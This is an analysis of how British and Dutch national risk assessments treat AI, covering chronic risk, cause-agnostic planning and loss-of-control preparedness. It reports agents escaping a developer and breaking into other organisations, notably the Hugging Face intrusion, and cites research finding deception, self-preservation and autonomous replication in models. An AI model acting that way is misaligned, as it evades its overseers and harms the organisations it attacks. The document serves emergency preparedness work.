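A slow decline in human oversight of AI is also a chronic risk. Staff at a benefits office might at first check every decision that an AI system recommends. A few years later they check one in ten, and eventually they look only at appeals. Experienced caseworkers leave and the office does not replace them. Each step saves money and none is an emergency. A policy response, such as a legal minimum of human checks, would suit the problem well. But no event prompts one, and by the time somebody notices the decline, the people who could take the work back may have left.

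Suppose the system stops working one morning, and several hospitals and banks that use the same model lose their systems too. The failure is acute and could come under the "digital resilience failure" entry. But how much harm it does depends on choices managers made over the previous decade, such as whether they kept trained staff and a manual procedure. An emergency planner can prepare for the outage but cannot stop organisations from becoming dependent on such systems.

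It makes sense to assess AI as both an acute and a chronic risk, as officials already do for terrorism, cyber attacks and animal disease. The register includes an outbreak of foot and mouth disease as an emergency, while the chronic analysis covers the steady burden of diseases such as bovine tuberculosis, which costs the government £70 million a year. Listing AI as a chronic risk is therefore no reason to leave an AI emergency out of the register.

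### How the two came apart

In the 2019 assessment, officials kept both kinds of risk on one list. Internal guidance from about that time told risk owners to describe a chronic risk as an increase in harm over a stated period, which let them score a continuing problem as something like an event.

Figures the UK government has since published on antimicrobial resistance show why this was awkward. Severe resistant infections in England rose by 6.6 per cent between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000, after a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. A scenario of a 5 per cent rise over those two years would have come true, but a scenario of a 10 per cent rise would not have. The likelihood score would therefore have depended heavily on the threshold the risk's owner happened to choose.

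Impact was no easier to score. The rise of about 3,600 infections would be enough for the top casualty score on the 2025 register's scale, but it was only about a sixteenth of the infections in 2022. If officials scored only the increase, they would leave out most of the harm.

The 2020 register was the last to include chronic risks, so antimicrobial resistance appeared on the public matrix in only one edition. Officials then removed chronic risks from the classified assessment, and the 2023 register left them out too. The UK government later said that leaving them out made the register easier for emergency planners to use, and that these risks needed a separate process.

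The split did not remove a scored entry for AI because there was none. In the 2023 register, officials named AI as a risk with implications for both kinds of assessment, and in 2025 they again described those implications as "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their two examples in 2025 were an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. Neither is a discrete emergency, so they gave no example of an acute risk.

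For almost two years, the public had no replacement for the entries on chronic risks. The new analysis was still classified in January 2025, when the government published only a list of its subjects, including AI. It published the analysis itself on 8 July 2025, as its first assessment designed specifically for medium and long-term risks. The list has 26 risks but the document has 25 entries, because officials were still reviewing the one on end-to-end encryption.

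### A method without scores

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, chose the risks after consulting departments and outside experts. They then assessed each one in three steps, as the UK government describes:

1. **Evidence review.** The team gathered research on the current state of the risk, and academics and officials from other departments challenged it.
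2. **Futures work.** The team used existing government scenarios, or held workshops where there were none, to work out how the risk might develop. Each entry separates short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties.
3. **Mapping of links.** The team identified which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

The government suggests that businesses and charities try a version of this themselves. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that members notice unexpected connections. It writes a short scenario that combines them, then traces the consequences in rings, from two or three years ahead to twenty. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and attacks become more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their networks, but too few people have the skills, so many firms stay exposed. Someone who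 studied only AI or only the labour market could easily miss this connection.

The team thought probability scoring was less effective for chronic risks because they are "systemic and enduring". It did not elaborate, but both features make scoring difficult. Resistant infections happen every year, so the chance of at least one within five years is 100 per cent, and a likelihood score adds no information. Much of the harm also arises through other risks, as in the pandemic example, so it is hard to say how much of the impact is due to resistance.

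The drawback is that nobody can rank the risks without scores. A minister cannot use the analysis to tell whether AI deserves money before antimicrobial resistance, or how either compares with a flood. A later edition could describe a risk as having grown, but there would be no scores to compare.

The team counted links, which allows a limited comparison. State threats have the most links, including 11 to acute risks. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so the team concluded that it needs measures aimed at it directly. However, these counts give equal weight to weak and strong links, and the published maps are rough in places. The demographic change map has a caption about floods and sewage that seems to belong to the pollution entry.

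The split also had advantages. Officials could include AI without first agreeing on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. They could also look much further ahead than five years and consider prevention, which had tended to be neglected under the old influenza scenario. Each entry also covers the benefits of acting and, often, ways the future might turn out well.

Besides scores, the entries lack a named risk owner and a list of the capabilities the country would need. The government also warns that the mitigations are examples and may not be current policy. Officials could make a department responsible for each risk even without assigning probabilities.

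They could also say what would count as a risk getting worse. For antimicrobial resistance, the number of infections is a fairly good measure. The headline figure for AI is the computing power used to train models, which the government says doubles every three to four months. That figure measures how much developers are putting into AI and has little to do with harm or human control. More useful figures might be the share of decisions that people still check, or how long a hospital could run without its AI systems.

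### What the AI entry covers

The entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. The UK government says that rapid progress could outpace safety measures, but most of the dangers it describes are more familiar, including biased decisions, breaches of privacy and copyright, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse material. For the longer term, the government considers job losses, lower tax revenue and an arms race between countries that makes agreement on misuse harder.

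This entry therefore gives misuse a good deal of attention. It covers the failure of AI systems mainly as biased output and "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful material in training data. It does not discuss many services failing at once because they rely on the same model. Neither this entry nor the rest of the document mentions loss of control. The closest the government comes is a general reference to "serious and novel security risks" that could emerge from AI.

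The map of links follows the same pattern. It connects AI with seven other risks, two of which are acute: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both cases, people use AI to do harm. The map does not link AI directly to an accident or a system failure, but the entry on digital platforms links to both AI and a technological failure in the financial system. The maps show only examples, so a missing link does not prove that officials considered a connection and rejected it.

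The entry lists three mitigations. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises governments, the NHS AI Lab brings health services together with researchers and technology companies, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research works on cyber resilience. The institute's testing could help with loss of control as well as misuse. But the list includes no legal duty on AI developers and no plan for what to do when a system fails. The entries on cyber attacks and disinformation, by contrast, both cite laws that companies must obey.

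In a parliamentary answer on loss of control, which Parallel Parliament dates to February 2026, Jarvis said that AI already featured as a chronic risk. That was true of AI in general, but officials had not moved loss of control from the public register to the chronic analysis, because neither public document included it. It appeared only in the technology department's own AI risk register. An internal version of the chronic analysis may cover more than the published one.

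### Joining the halves again

Because the two kinds of risk are now assessed separately, the UK government's 2026 guide requires owners to provide evidence at every update of how chronic risks appear in, interact with and worsen acute events. The owner of the digital outage entry, for instance, should now have to consider how far organisations have come to depend on AI. This is an improvement for the sudden failure described earlier, where one assessment covers the outage and the other covers the years of growing dependence.

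The rule will help less with loss of control, because it relies on the published analysis of chronic risks, whose AI entry has plenty on attackers but almost nothing on systems that escape their operators. The rule also applies only to emergencies that already have an owner, so it doesn't require anyone to write an entry for an emergency caused by the AI system itself.

The guide does not specify whether this evidence must change a score or whether the government will publish any of it. Without those details, outsiders will find it hard to tell a careful analysis from a sentence an official added to satisfy the rule.

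### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's later *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) does include loss of control. It describes five ways AI might develop by the end of the decade. The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department on the scenarios, which it wrote for policymakers in every field.

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They began with five important but highly uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the self-contradictory ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 update, the office rewrote the evidence and made the effect on jobs a sixth factor, separate from how widely people use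 AI.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many organisations adopt AI, and security measures struggle to contain the harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and international standards keep most systems secure |
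| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | AI does most tasks without people, many lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers neglect safety as they race each other, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks |

The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm if governments do not intervene. It lists AI systems operating outside human control, and human dependence on AI, among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in AI capability. The office had helped write the chronic risks analysis less than a year earlier, so it is very unlikely that loss of control was left out of that analysis because government scientists considered it too far-fetched to plan for.

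The five futures each describe how a whole society might change over several years, whereas each scenario in the register describes a single emergency. The futures can overlap, or one can turn into another, and the office gives no likelihood for any of them. A county planner could not use a future such as Take-Off to work out how many hospital beds to prepare.

The office also left out any action by the British government, much as officials had left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario. But here departments are supposed to add their own policies to each future and see which ones would still work.

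It gives no likelihoods, on the grounds that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation cannot resolve. That seems a little too strong, since forecasters do put probabilities on the progress of AI and later evidence can show who was closer. Without likelihoods, a department that would rather change nothing could also test its plans only against Slow Burn. Requiring every department to use at least one of the harsher futures would prevent this without anyone having to agree on how likely each one is.

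The office's own evidence also makes "chronic" seem an odd label for AI, because it shows change that is hard to call gradual. The office cites estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. The estimates rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. They cover only software work, and the office cautions against assuming that models can work as independently in other fields. The government plans to replace the analysis of chronic risks before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

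A risk owner could combine the two kinds of scenario by placing one emergency in several futures. For example, a fault might disable the AI tools in dozens of hospitals for a week. In Augmented Growth, doctors and nurses still take part in most of the work, so they could probably carry on more slowly. In Transformation Economy, many of those staff would have left or lost practice, and the same fault might close emergency departments. The owner would have to estimate the impact separately for each future, and the difference would show how much of the harm came from a dependence on AI that the country still had time to limit.

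## Planning for consequences whatever the cause

After a blackout, a hospital needs generators and fuel whether a storm, a software fault or a saboteur cut the power. A government can therefore prepare for many emergencies it has never listed. This is why a national register can be fairly short, and it is also the best argument for leaving AI out of the register.

British officials treat the register as a sample of dangers. In guidance disclosed to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government called its classified assessment "pragmatically selective". The Cabinet Office later wrote that the chosen risks should provide a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning. River floods, chemical leaks and terrorist attacks can all force thousands of people from their homes, so planners need only a few severe scenarios to estimate how many buses and rest centres the country might need.

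### From scenarios to planning assumptions

Planning assumptions give the largest plausible scale and duration of each common consequence. Each risk owner fills in a standard form with estimates of deaths, evacuations, energy disruption and other effects. Departments and local responders then build enough capacity to meet the largest estimates.

Suppose a flood would leave 60,000 people needing shelter for a week, and a chemical leak would leave 20,000 needing it for a month. Officials might ask planners to prepare to shelter 60,000 people for up to a month. That is more than either scenario requires, so it leaves some margin for an emergency that nobody listed.

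The method works only if the sample of scenarios is good. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an American example. Officials once derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism. Britain's two disease scenarios before Covid-19 had a similar flaw, since neither required mass testing.

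The disclosed guidance also limited how far generic planning should go. Officials coloured the risk matrix to show which risks probably needed their own plan. They used generic plans for risks of limited or moderate impact, and judged severe but less likely risks case by case. If an AI emergency is not on the matrix, officials following this process do not consider whether it needs its own plan.

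### Emergencies that arrive together

The same guidance defined linked risks as ones that happen at about the same time because they share a cause or one causes the other. A severe storm makes river flooding more likely, for example, and drought often accompanies a heatwave. Compound risks have no common cause, but one makes the other much more harmful, as when heavy snow falls during a fuel shortage.

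AI could be involved in both linked and compound emergencies. If AI agents disable a power company and a water company's pumps stop as a result, the two emergencies are linked. If a hospital's AI tools happen to fail during a pandemic, the emergencies are compound.

A risk amplifier makes other listed risks more likely or more harmful without having its own entry, and it need not be an event. Climate change does this to floods and wildfires, and many officials see AI as an amplifier too.

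Linked risks make it harder to justify leaving AI out of the register entirely. If one group of escaped AI agents disrupted a water company, a bank and a hospital, the register would not include the shared cause, and no risk owner would have a reason to plan for all three disruptions at once.

### The argument that AI needs no entry

The case for treating AI only as an amplifier runs as follows:

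- Harm from AI reaches the public in familiar forms, such as power cuts, cyber attacks, disease or disorder.
- The state already plans for these.
- AI therefore matters because it makes listed risks more likely or more severe, and officials can record that in the existing entries.

The UK government takes a similar position in its guide to the 2026 register. It promises to monitor how AI affects the risks already listed, and gives the example that AI can "automate the process of launching cyber-attacks". It also promises to prepare for common consequences "regardless of their cause", with national stockpiles and expert response teams.

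This approach keeps responsibility for attacks on water pumps with the officials who understand the pumps, and nobody has to estimate the probability of an "AI emergency" in general. It also avoids counting the same deaths under both AI and pandemics.

In December 2024, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) set out a detailed version of this view in *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). They concluded that AI very probably strengthens existing threats. In their view, the danger comes from people's intentions and how they apply the technology, which is not itself a threat.

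They described how AI might harm each of the six national interests used in the Dutch national risk assessment, from territorial security to the international legal order, but did not try to measure how large the threat was. Their conclusion therefore supports treating AI as an amplifier, but does not show that amplification is the only thing to plan for.

Two passages in the analysis describe risks beyond amplification. The Dutch officials warned that if society depends heavily on AI, a malfunction could cause anything from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital services, even without an attacker. They also considered autonomous AI that takes control from people. They did not rule it out, but judged that it was not a threat for the time being and that the chance of it affecting national security was very small, because no existing system could survive and copy itself independently.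 That judgement is now two years old, and it came about eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents were far from a takeover, but they are a good reason to repeat the assessment.

A government can plan for the consequences that different hazards share and still name AI as a hazard. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

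### Three cases

If criminals used AI agents to break into a water company and shut down its treatment works, people would need tankers and bottled water, and hospitals and schools would need them first. These needs would be the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware, so the amplifier argument works well here.

But it works only if the risk's owner changes the figures. With AI, one group might attack five water companies in the same week, and a region that expected to borrow tankers from its neighbours would find them all in use. The government already warns that an outage may overwhelm standard responses if it affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks. Officials could plan for this by writing a linked scenario for several companies, without creating an entry for AI.

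If an AI model that thousands of organisations rely on stopped working, the harm would be familiar. The register's scenario for a digital outage already includes the loss of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is less certain that existing plans would cope. A hospital may not know that its backup product runs on the same model, and the people in charge of the response may also have been using that model to sort emergency calls or summarise reports.

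The model might also be working properly but unavailable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access to the public one on 1 July. That model had been on general release for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few essential services can have depended on it. A similar order against a model that British hospitals had used for years could cause an emergency, and British ministers would have no power to reverse the order.

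In a loss-of-control scenario, AI agents escape from a developer, spread through other organisations' computers and disrupt services. Much of the harm would again be familiar, and general preparations would help the victims. But the agents would still be active while responders worked, and restoring a hospital's network would achieve little if the agents could break back in.

Pandemics also have familiar consequences, such as full hospitals, absent staff and deaths, and the state has general plans for all of these. They still need their own entry because somebody also has to slow the spread of the disease. Familiar consequences are therefore not a sufficient reason to leave a risk out of the assessment.

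### Where the response differs

| What matters in the response | Attack on water | Model failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company soon loses sight of its own systems | Obvious if the model stops, harder if its answers get worse | Victims may not know that their break-ins are connected |
| Authority to order a shutdown | Seldom needed: the company can isolate its equipment | Needed if a faulty model is still running | Essential, over computers with many different owners |
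| Foreign companies | May help to trace the attacker | Control the repair | Control the model and many of the computers |
| Several countries at once | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Responders who rely on the system | Few | Possibly many | Possibly many, if a shutdown disables their tools |

The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 supports both sides of the argument about detection. The company's staff and security software stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, which is what planners hope for when they prepare regardless of cause. But OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, as Perez recounts. If the agents had been attacking a dozen other organisations, each might have spent those days defending itself alone while the agents kept running.

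It is often unclear who could order the source to stop. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a shutdown, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may press it or when.

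Even a minister with full legal authority to stop an AI system could do little if no one had built a way to carry out the order. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 kept in the analysis, about 80 per cent showed no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the gap was mostly technical for AI agents and mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

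British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but these would have little force over a data centre abroad. The government has asked for views ahead of a review of the Act, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). The review would be a good opportunity to decide who may order that an AI system be stopped and which foreign governments Britain would need to call.

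Exercises suggest that other European governments face the same questions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to a scenario in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, an invented state-backed model, to launch cyber attacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and found international negotiations too slow to help. In the second round, a rival model that anyone could download appeared, which left them with no single company to pressure.

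This was a misuse scenario, the type that the amplifier argument handles best. Officials knew what a cyber attack was but still struggled with the parts of the response specific to AI. Three sessions on one invented crisis cannot show how often this would happen, but they suggest that even the owners of ordinary cyber entries need to plan for dealing with an AI developer.

### Preparing for a loss of control

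A year earlier, RAND researchers had examined loss of control itself in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). They defined it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They divided the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and looked for gaps in governments' and developers' preparations for each. They considered such incidents increasingly plausible because researchers had seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models.

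On detection, they found no agreement about which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Governments relied largely on tests and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The researchers recommended a shared definition with criteria for recognising an incident, better standard tests, and more information sharing, including tracking who holds large amounts of computing power.

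They found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They wanted developers to write escalation procedures and practise them, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had already illustrated why that protection matters with a scenario for the US government in which worried staff at an AI company do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposed a hotline staffed by specialists, inspectors inside the companies and regular drills.

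Somani and colleagues judged that firewalls and malware detection were essential for containment but might not be enough, and that containment might fail if a system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They called for fast, flexible containment measures, more research, and stronger protection against model theft. This is the least developed part of their advice, and the field has the same weakness. Gruetzemacher (2026) noted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little work dealt with what to do after control has been lost.

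Weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the alarm in July, which is consistent with these findings. Most of the recommendations would help with more than loss of control. For example, a reporting duty and a rehearsed channel for contacting developers would also be useful when a model fails or criminals misuse one.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify which capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis, and left an audit of existing capabilities to later work. They planned eight scenarios for each of four threats: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyber attacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each scenario, they rated whether a government would need a capability and whether it could supply that capability in time. They provisionally judged that existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber threats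 but would struggle more with loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could cause the whole response to fail.

The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, none more than twice, and call the results illustrative. Even so, the pattern matches the three cases above and suggests that the extra preparation might be modest in scope. Ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure were the only capabilities that the very worst scenarios required and lesser catastrophes did not. Britain could add those to its general planning without writing a separate AI version of every hospital and water plan, but a department would first have to take responsibility for them.

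## How assessments are revised: fixed editions, continuous updates and the events that prompt change

Officials revise a risk assessment by adding or removing entries, rewriting scenarios and changing scores. Something would have to prompt them to add an entry for loss of control over AI, and the last two British registers give some idea of what usually prompts a new entry.

### Four ways to learn

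Officials can learn from a disaster, new data, outside challenge or foresight. Each of these sources needs its own test, because almost any change can be presented as good planning in hindsight.

| Way of learning | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | A harmful event or near miss, at home or abroad, exposes a missing or mistaken entry | A named event before the change, and a change that fits what the event revealed |
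| New data | Measurement or analysis alters the estimate for a known danger | A study, dataset or model newer than the last edition, and a revision it explains |
| Outside challenge | An inquiry, committee, academic or expert panel finds a fault | A dated criticism that officials accepted before making the change |
| Foresight | Officials prepare for something that has not yet happened on a comparable scale | A forecast or scenario that predates the first such event, and an entry based on it |

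Germany's 2012 pandemic scenario counts as foresight because it described a coronavirus outbreak far larger than any on record. A change can also have several causes. Britain, for example, rewrote its pandemic entry after Covid-19, and the public inquiry then pressed for further changes to the method.

### What prompted the 2026 changes

The government announced seven new risks in July 2026, but its publications name eight. Seven may be right, because the register grew from 89 risks in the 2025 edition to 95 in the 2026 edition, which fits seven additions and one removal. If there were eight additions, officials must also have merged or dropped another entry, or changed how they count.

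The table includes all eight, along with the changes to older entries that the government explained. Most of the reasons come from the UK government's guide to the 2026 register.

| Change in 2026 | Public reason | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| New: digital resilience failure | The global IT outage of July 2024 | Disaster |
| New: cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector | Disaster, on a small scale |
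| New: cyber attack on data infrastructure | Growing reliance on vulnerable technology | Unclear |
| New: disruption to data infrastructure | The same | Unclear |
| New: interference in the democratic process | A "new and emerging" area | Unclear |
| New: disruption to the criminal justice system | New pressures on essential services | Unclear |
| New: accidental damage to the gas transmission network | The same | Unclear |
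| New: cyber attack on police systems | None in the guide | Unknown |
| National power outage updated | The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal | Disaster abroad |
| Impact of losing drinking water raised | Further analysis | New data |
| Several state and terrorist risks revised | Further evidence | New data |
| Disruption of Russian gas supplies removed | Less dependence on Russian gas | New data |

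The government linked two of the eight additions to specific kinds of event, gave general reasons for five and left one unexplained. Across all twelve rows, three changes followed events and three followed new data. The government credited none of them to an outside review or a forecast.

A change explained only by the general reasons could have come from any of the four ways of learning. For example, ministers designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave a department a reason to write entries about them. The July 2024 outage may have had the same effect.

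The entry on democratic interference is also hard to classify. Defence Online (2026) reported that the entry followed new protections announced the week before, including a cap on overseas donations. But in 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had criticised the government's handling of Russian interference, so outside challenge may have played a part.

In its *Supplementary Written evidence* to a Lords committee in April 2026, the National Police Chiefs' Council described the attack on police systems. It thought that AI-enhanced attack methods, easier access to hacking tools and international instability had all increased the danger, but did not say which of these, if any, had led officials to add the entry. The council also recalled the "huge pressure" that the riots of summer 2024 put on the criminal justice system, which is a plausible origin for another of the new risks.

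### The silent changes of 2025

The UK government listed 11 key changes in its January 2025 register but gave no reasons for them. Officials added no risks, but they updated four scenarios, changed three scores, revised the variations on three entries and removed the matrix for malicious drones.

Some causes are easy to guess. The likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3 after Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. The impact of African swine fever also rose from 2 to 3, but no obvious event explains it. Guessing would attribute too many changes to disasters, because they are better known than revisions to models, which few people outside government see. All 11 changes therefore have to stay unclassified.

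Some changes do not reflect new knowledge about the risks. The largest change to the list came in 2023, when it grew from 38 risks to 89, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. Many of the added risks were already in the classified assessment, and the government had decided to publish them.

The stated reasons for the 2026 changes may not be the real ones either. A well-known outage is a convenient public explanation, and the evidence that decided a change to an attack risk may be secret. The old entry rules also encouraged departments to cite past emergencies to support a proposal, so an official who foresaw a danger might have waited for an incident to cite.

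Even so, events appear to be the clearest reasons for new entries, while data more often changed existing ones. Outside challenge has mostly changed the method. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, a minister said that a great deal of external challenge had made the classified assessment more robust. Such changes can be slow. In 2021 the engineers recommended using several scenarios for each risk, and the Cabinet Office is now reviewing how to consider them, with changes to follow from 2027.

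Businesses seem to learn in much the same way, responding much more to emergencies than to abstract warnings. Two days after the 2026 register came out, Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that invitations to business events had surged since the cyber attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. "The emergency itself is the signal to people", he said (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

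As an example of learning from data, Hargreaves also said that officials now have a map of Britain's critical infrastructure, covering who owns it and what it depends on. When conflict broke out in the Middle East, they could show ministers its likely effects on the first day, whereas some problems caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine had taken time to emerge. A similar map could help with AI if it recorded which services rely on the same model.

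The register came out on 14 July 2026, before OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, so that incident could not have prompted an entry. The next edition will be a better test of whether officials treat escaped agents as they treated the reported attacks on water companies.

Revisions may still take a long time. In his foreword to the January 2025 register, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that the CrowdStrike outage had revealed how widely a technology failure could affect essential services. The register had no entry for such a failure until July 2026, almost exactly two years after the outage.

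### From fixed rounds to continuous reassessment

UK officials used to reassess every risk in one round. In January 2025 the government announced that the classified assessment had become "dynamic", meaning risk owners could update an entry whenever evidence or circumstances changed.

In practice, the work still seems to run in cycles, though shorter ones. In June 2025 the UK Government referred to a cycle of updates earlier that year and another that had just begun. By April 2026 the National Police Chiefs' Council described the police entry as part of the "cycle 5 update". If the first cycle produced the January 2025 register, officials have since completed a cycle roughly every four or five months.

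Outside experts take part in each cycle. The government had set up five advisory groups by June 2025 and planned three more by early 2026. Their subjects include human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services. Economists joined for the cycle that began in June 2025. If an update raises a risk's impact substantially, officials mark that risk as a priority for a national exercise. The loss of drinking water seems an obvious candidate, since officials raised its impact to 5 in the 2026 register.

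In its first 18 months, the new process produced the additions, removal and revised scores in the table, along with any changes that remain classified. It also let some responders see risks early. Police chiefs, for example, were discussing the attack on their systems 11 weeks before the entry on it became public.

Readers of the public register saw much less of the improvement. In January 2025 the UK government promised to update it "on a dynamic basis", but the next edition came out 18 months later. In March 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that both the classified and public versions were under "continual review", according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026). By July the government promised updates only "at appropriate intervals". The gap between the 2023 and 2025 editions was about 17 months, and the government published six editions between 2008 and 2017,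 so the public register is not coming out noticeably more often than before.

Continuous reassessment also makes the register's scores harder to compare, because they no longer all date from about the same time, as they do when officials reassess everything together. The register listed 11 changes in January 2025, while nearly 80 other entries apparently stayed much as they had been in the 2022 assessment. A reader comparing two points on the matrix could therefore have been comparing a judgement from late 2024 with one more than two years older. Printing the date of the last review beside each score would solve most of this problem.

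A harder problem arises when one development affects many entries. Suppose a new AI model makes it much easier to break into computer networks. The owner of the health entry might take this into account in spring, the transport owner in autumn and the banking owner the following year. Until they had all finished, the register would contain different assumptions about the same technology. Officials could avoid this by giving every owner the same assessment of AI at the start of each cycle.

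Frequent updates also create work for the people who use them. In a spring 2026 newsletter, the coordinator of Cumbria's resilience forum said the forum expected to finish working through the 2025 updates in June, "just in time" for 15 more risks (Cumbria Fire and Rescue Service, 2026). One county's experience may not be typical, but it shows how a faster national process can simply move the delay to the local level.

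Frequent updates do not address the House of Lords committee's complaint that most plans deal with one emergency at a time. A plan could use last month's risk scores and still cover only one emergency.

### The Dutch series

The Netherlands has changed the timing of its assessments more than once. In its first national security strategy, in 2007, the Dutch government set up a cycle in which officials would look ahead for threats, write scenarios, score them and identify missing capabilities. They described the method in a 2009 guide.

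Under that method, analysts judged each scenario against ten criteria, including deaths, costs, disruption of daily life and damage to democratic institutions. The criteria covered five national interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, and social and political stability. They assigned likelihood to one of five classes, combined the impact scores and plotted the result on a risk diagram.

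The first Dutch assessments added scenarios roughly once a year and kept the earlier ones on the risk diagram, so they looked more like a running list than a series of complete editions. The Dutch assessments covered new technology mainly through familiar types of failure and attack, such as the loss of IT systems and, later, cyber conflict.

A network of research institutes took over the analysis in the early 2010s. For the 2016 National Risk Profile, it replaced the yearly additions with a broad survey of disasters and threats, from floods to financial crises. Cyber threats had their own theme, while wider technological change was mostly background.

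The network's next integrated analysis, in 2019, combined earlier results with newer studies. The government used it to prepare a new security strategy, in which ministers added the international legal order as a sixth national interest. Digital threats had become more prominent by then, but AI still mattered mainly for its possible effects on other risks.

The government-wide analysis of September 2022 was broader still and included the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. It, too, appears to treat AI mainly as a development that could strengthen other threats. It came out about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. British officials finished their assessment that autumn, so both countries completed a major review just before public attention turned to AI.

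In 2024, the Dutch analysts followed their earlier assessment with a trend analysis instead of rescoring everything. It described developments since 2022, including AI, that might change that assessment. In December 2024, the security services and the national counterterrorism coordinator published a separate study of AI, which also concluded that it strengthens existing threats.

The Dutch arrangement has two advantages over the British one. Researchers outside the ministries write the analysis, so independent experts help shape the list before it is settled, rather than only reviewing entries that departments have drafted. A trend analysis can also cover one technology across every theme, which is hard for British risk owners updating their own entries. However, if analysts describe a trend without rescoring the scenarios, planners must work out how much the older scores should change.

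The Dutch method included looking ahead from the beginning, but the assessments seem to have treated AI as an influence on other risks throughout the series. Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes systems escaping human control, but the public register still appears to have no entry for such an emergency. Officials in both countries have found it easier to write about a future danger than to add it to the assessment and score it.

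### What a delay costs

The British assessment completed in autumn 2022 was about ten months old when the government published the register based on it in August 2023, and some 27 months old when the next edition replaced it in January 2025. Two years can make a great deal of difference to an assessment of AI risk, though they make almost none to an assessment of earthquake risk.

If a capability doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, it grows 8-fold in one year (three doublings) and 512-fold in three years (nine doublings).

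The AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. It measured length by how long a human expert would need for the task.

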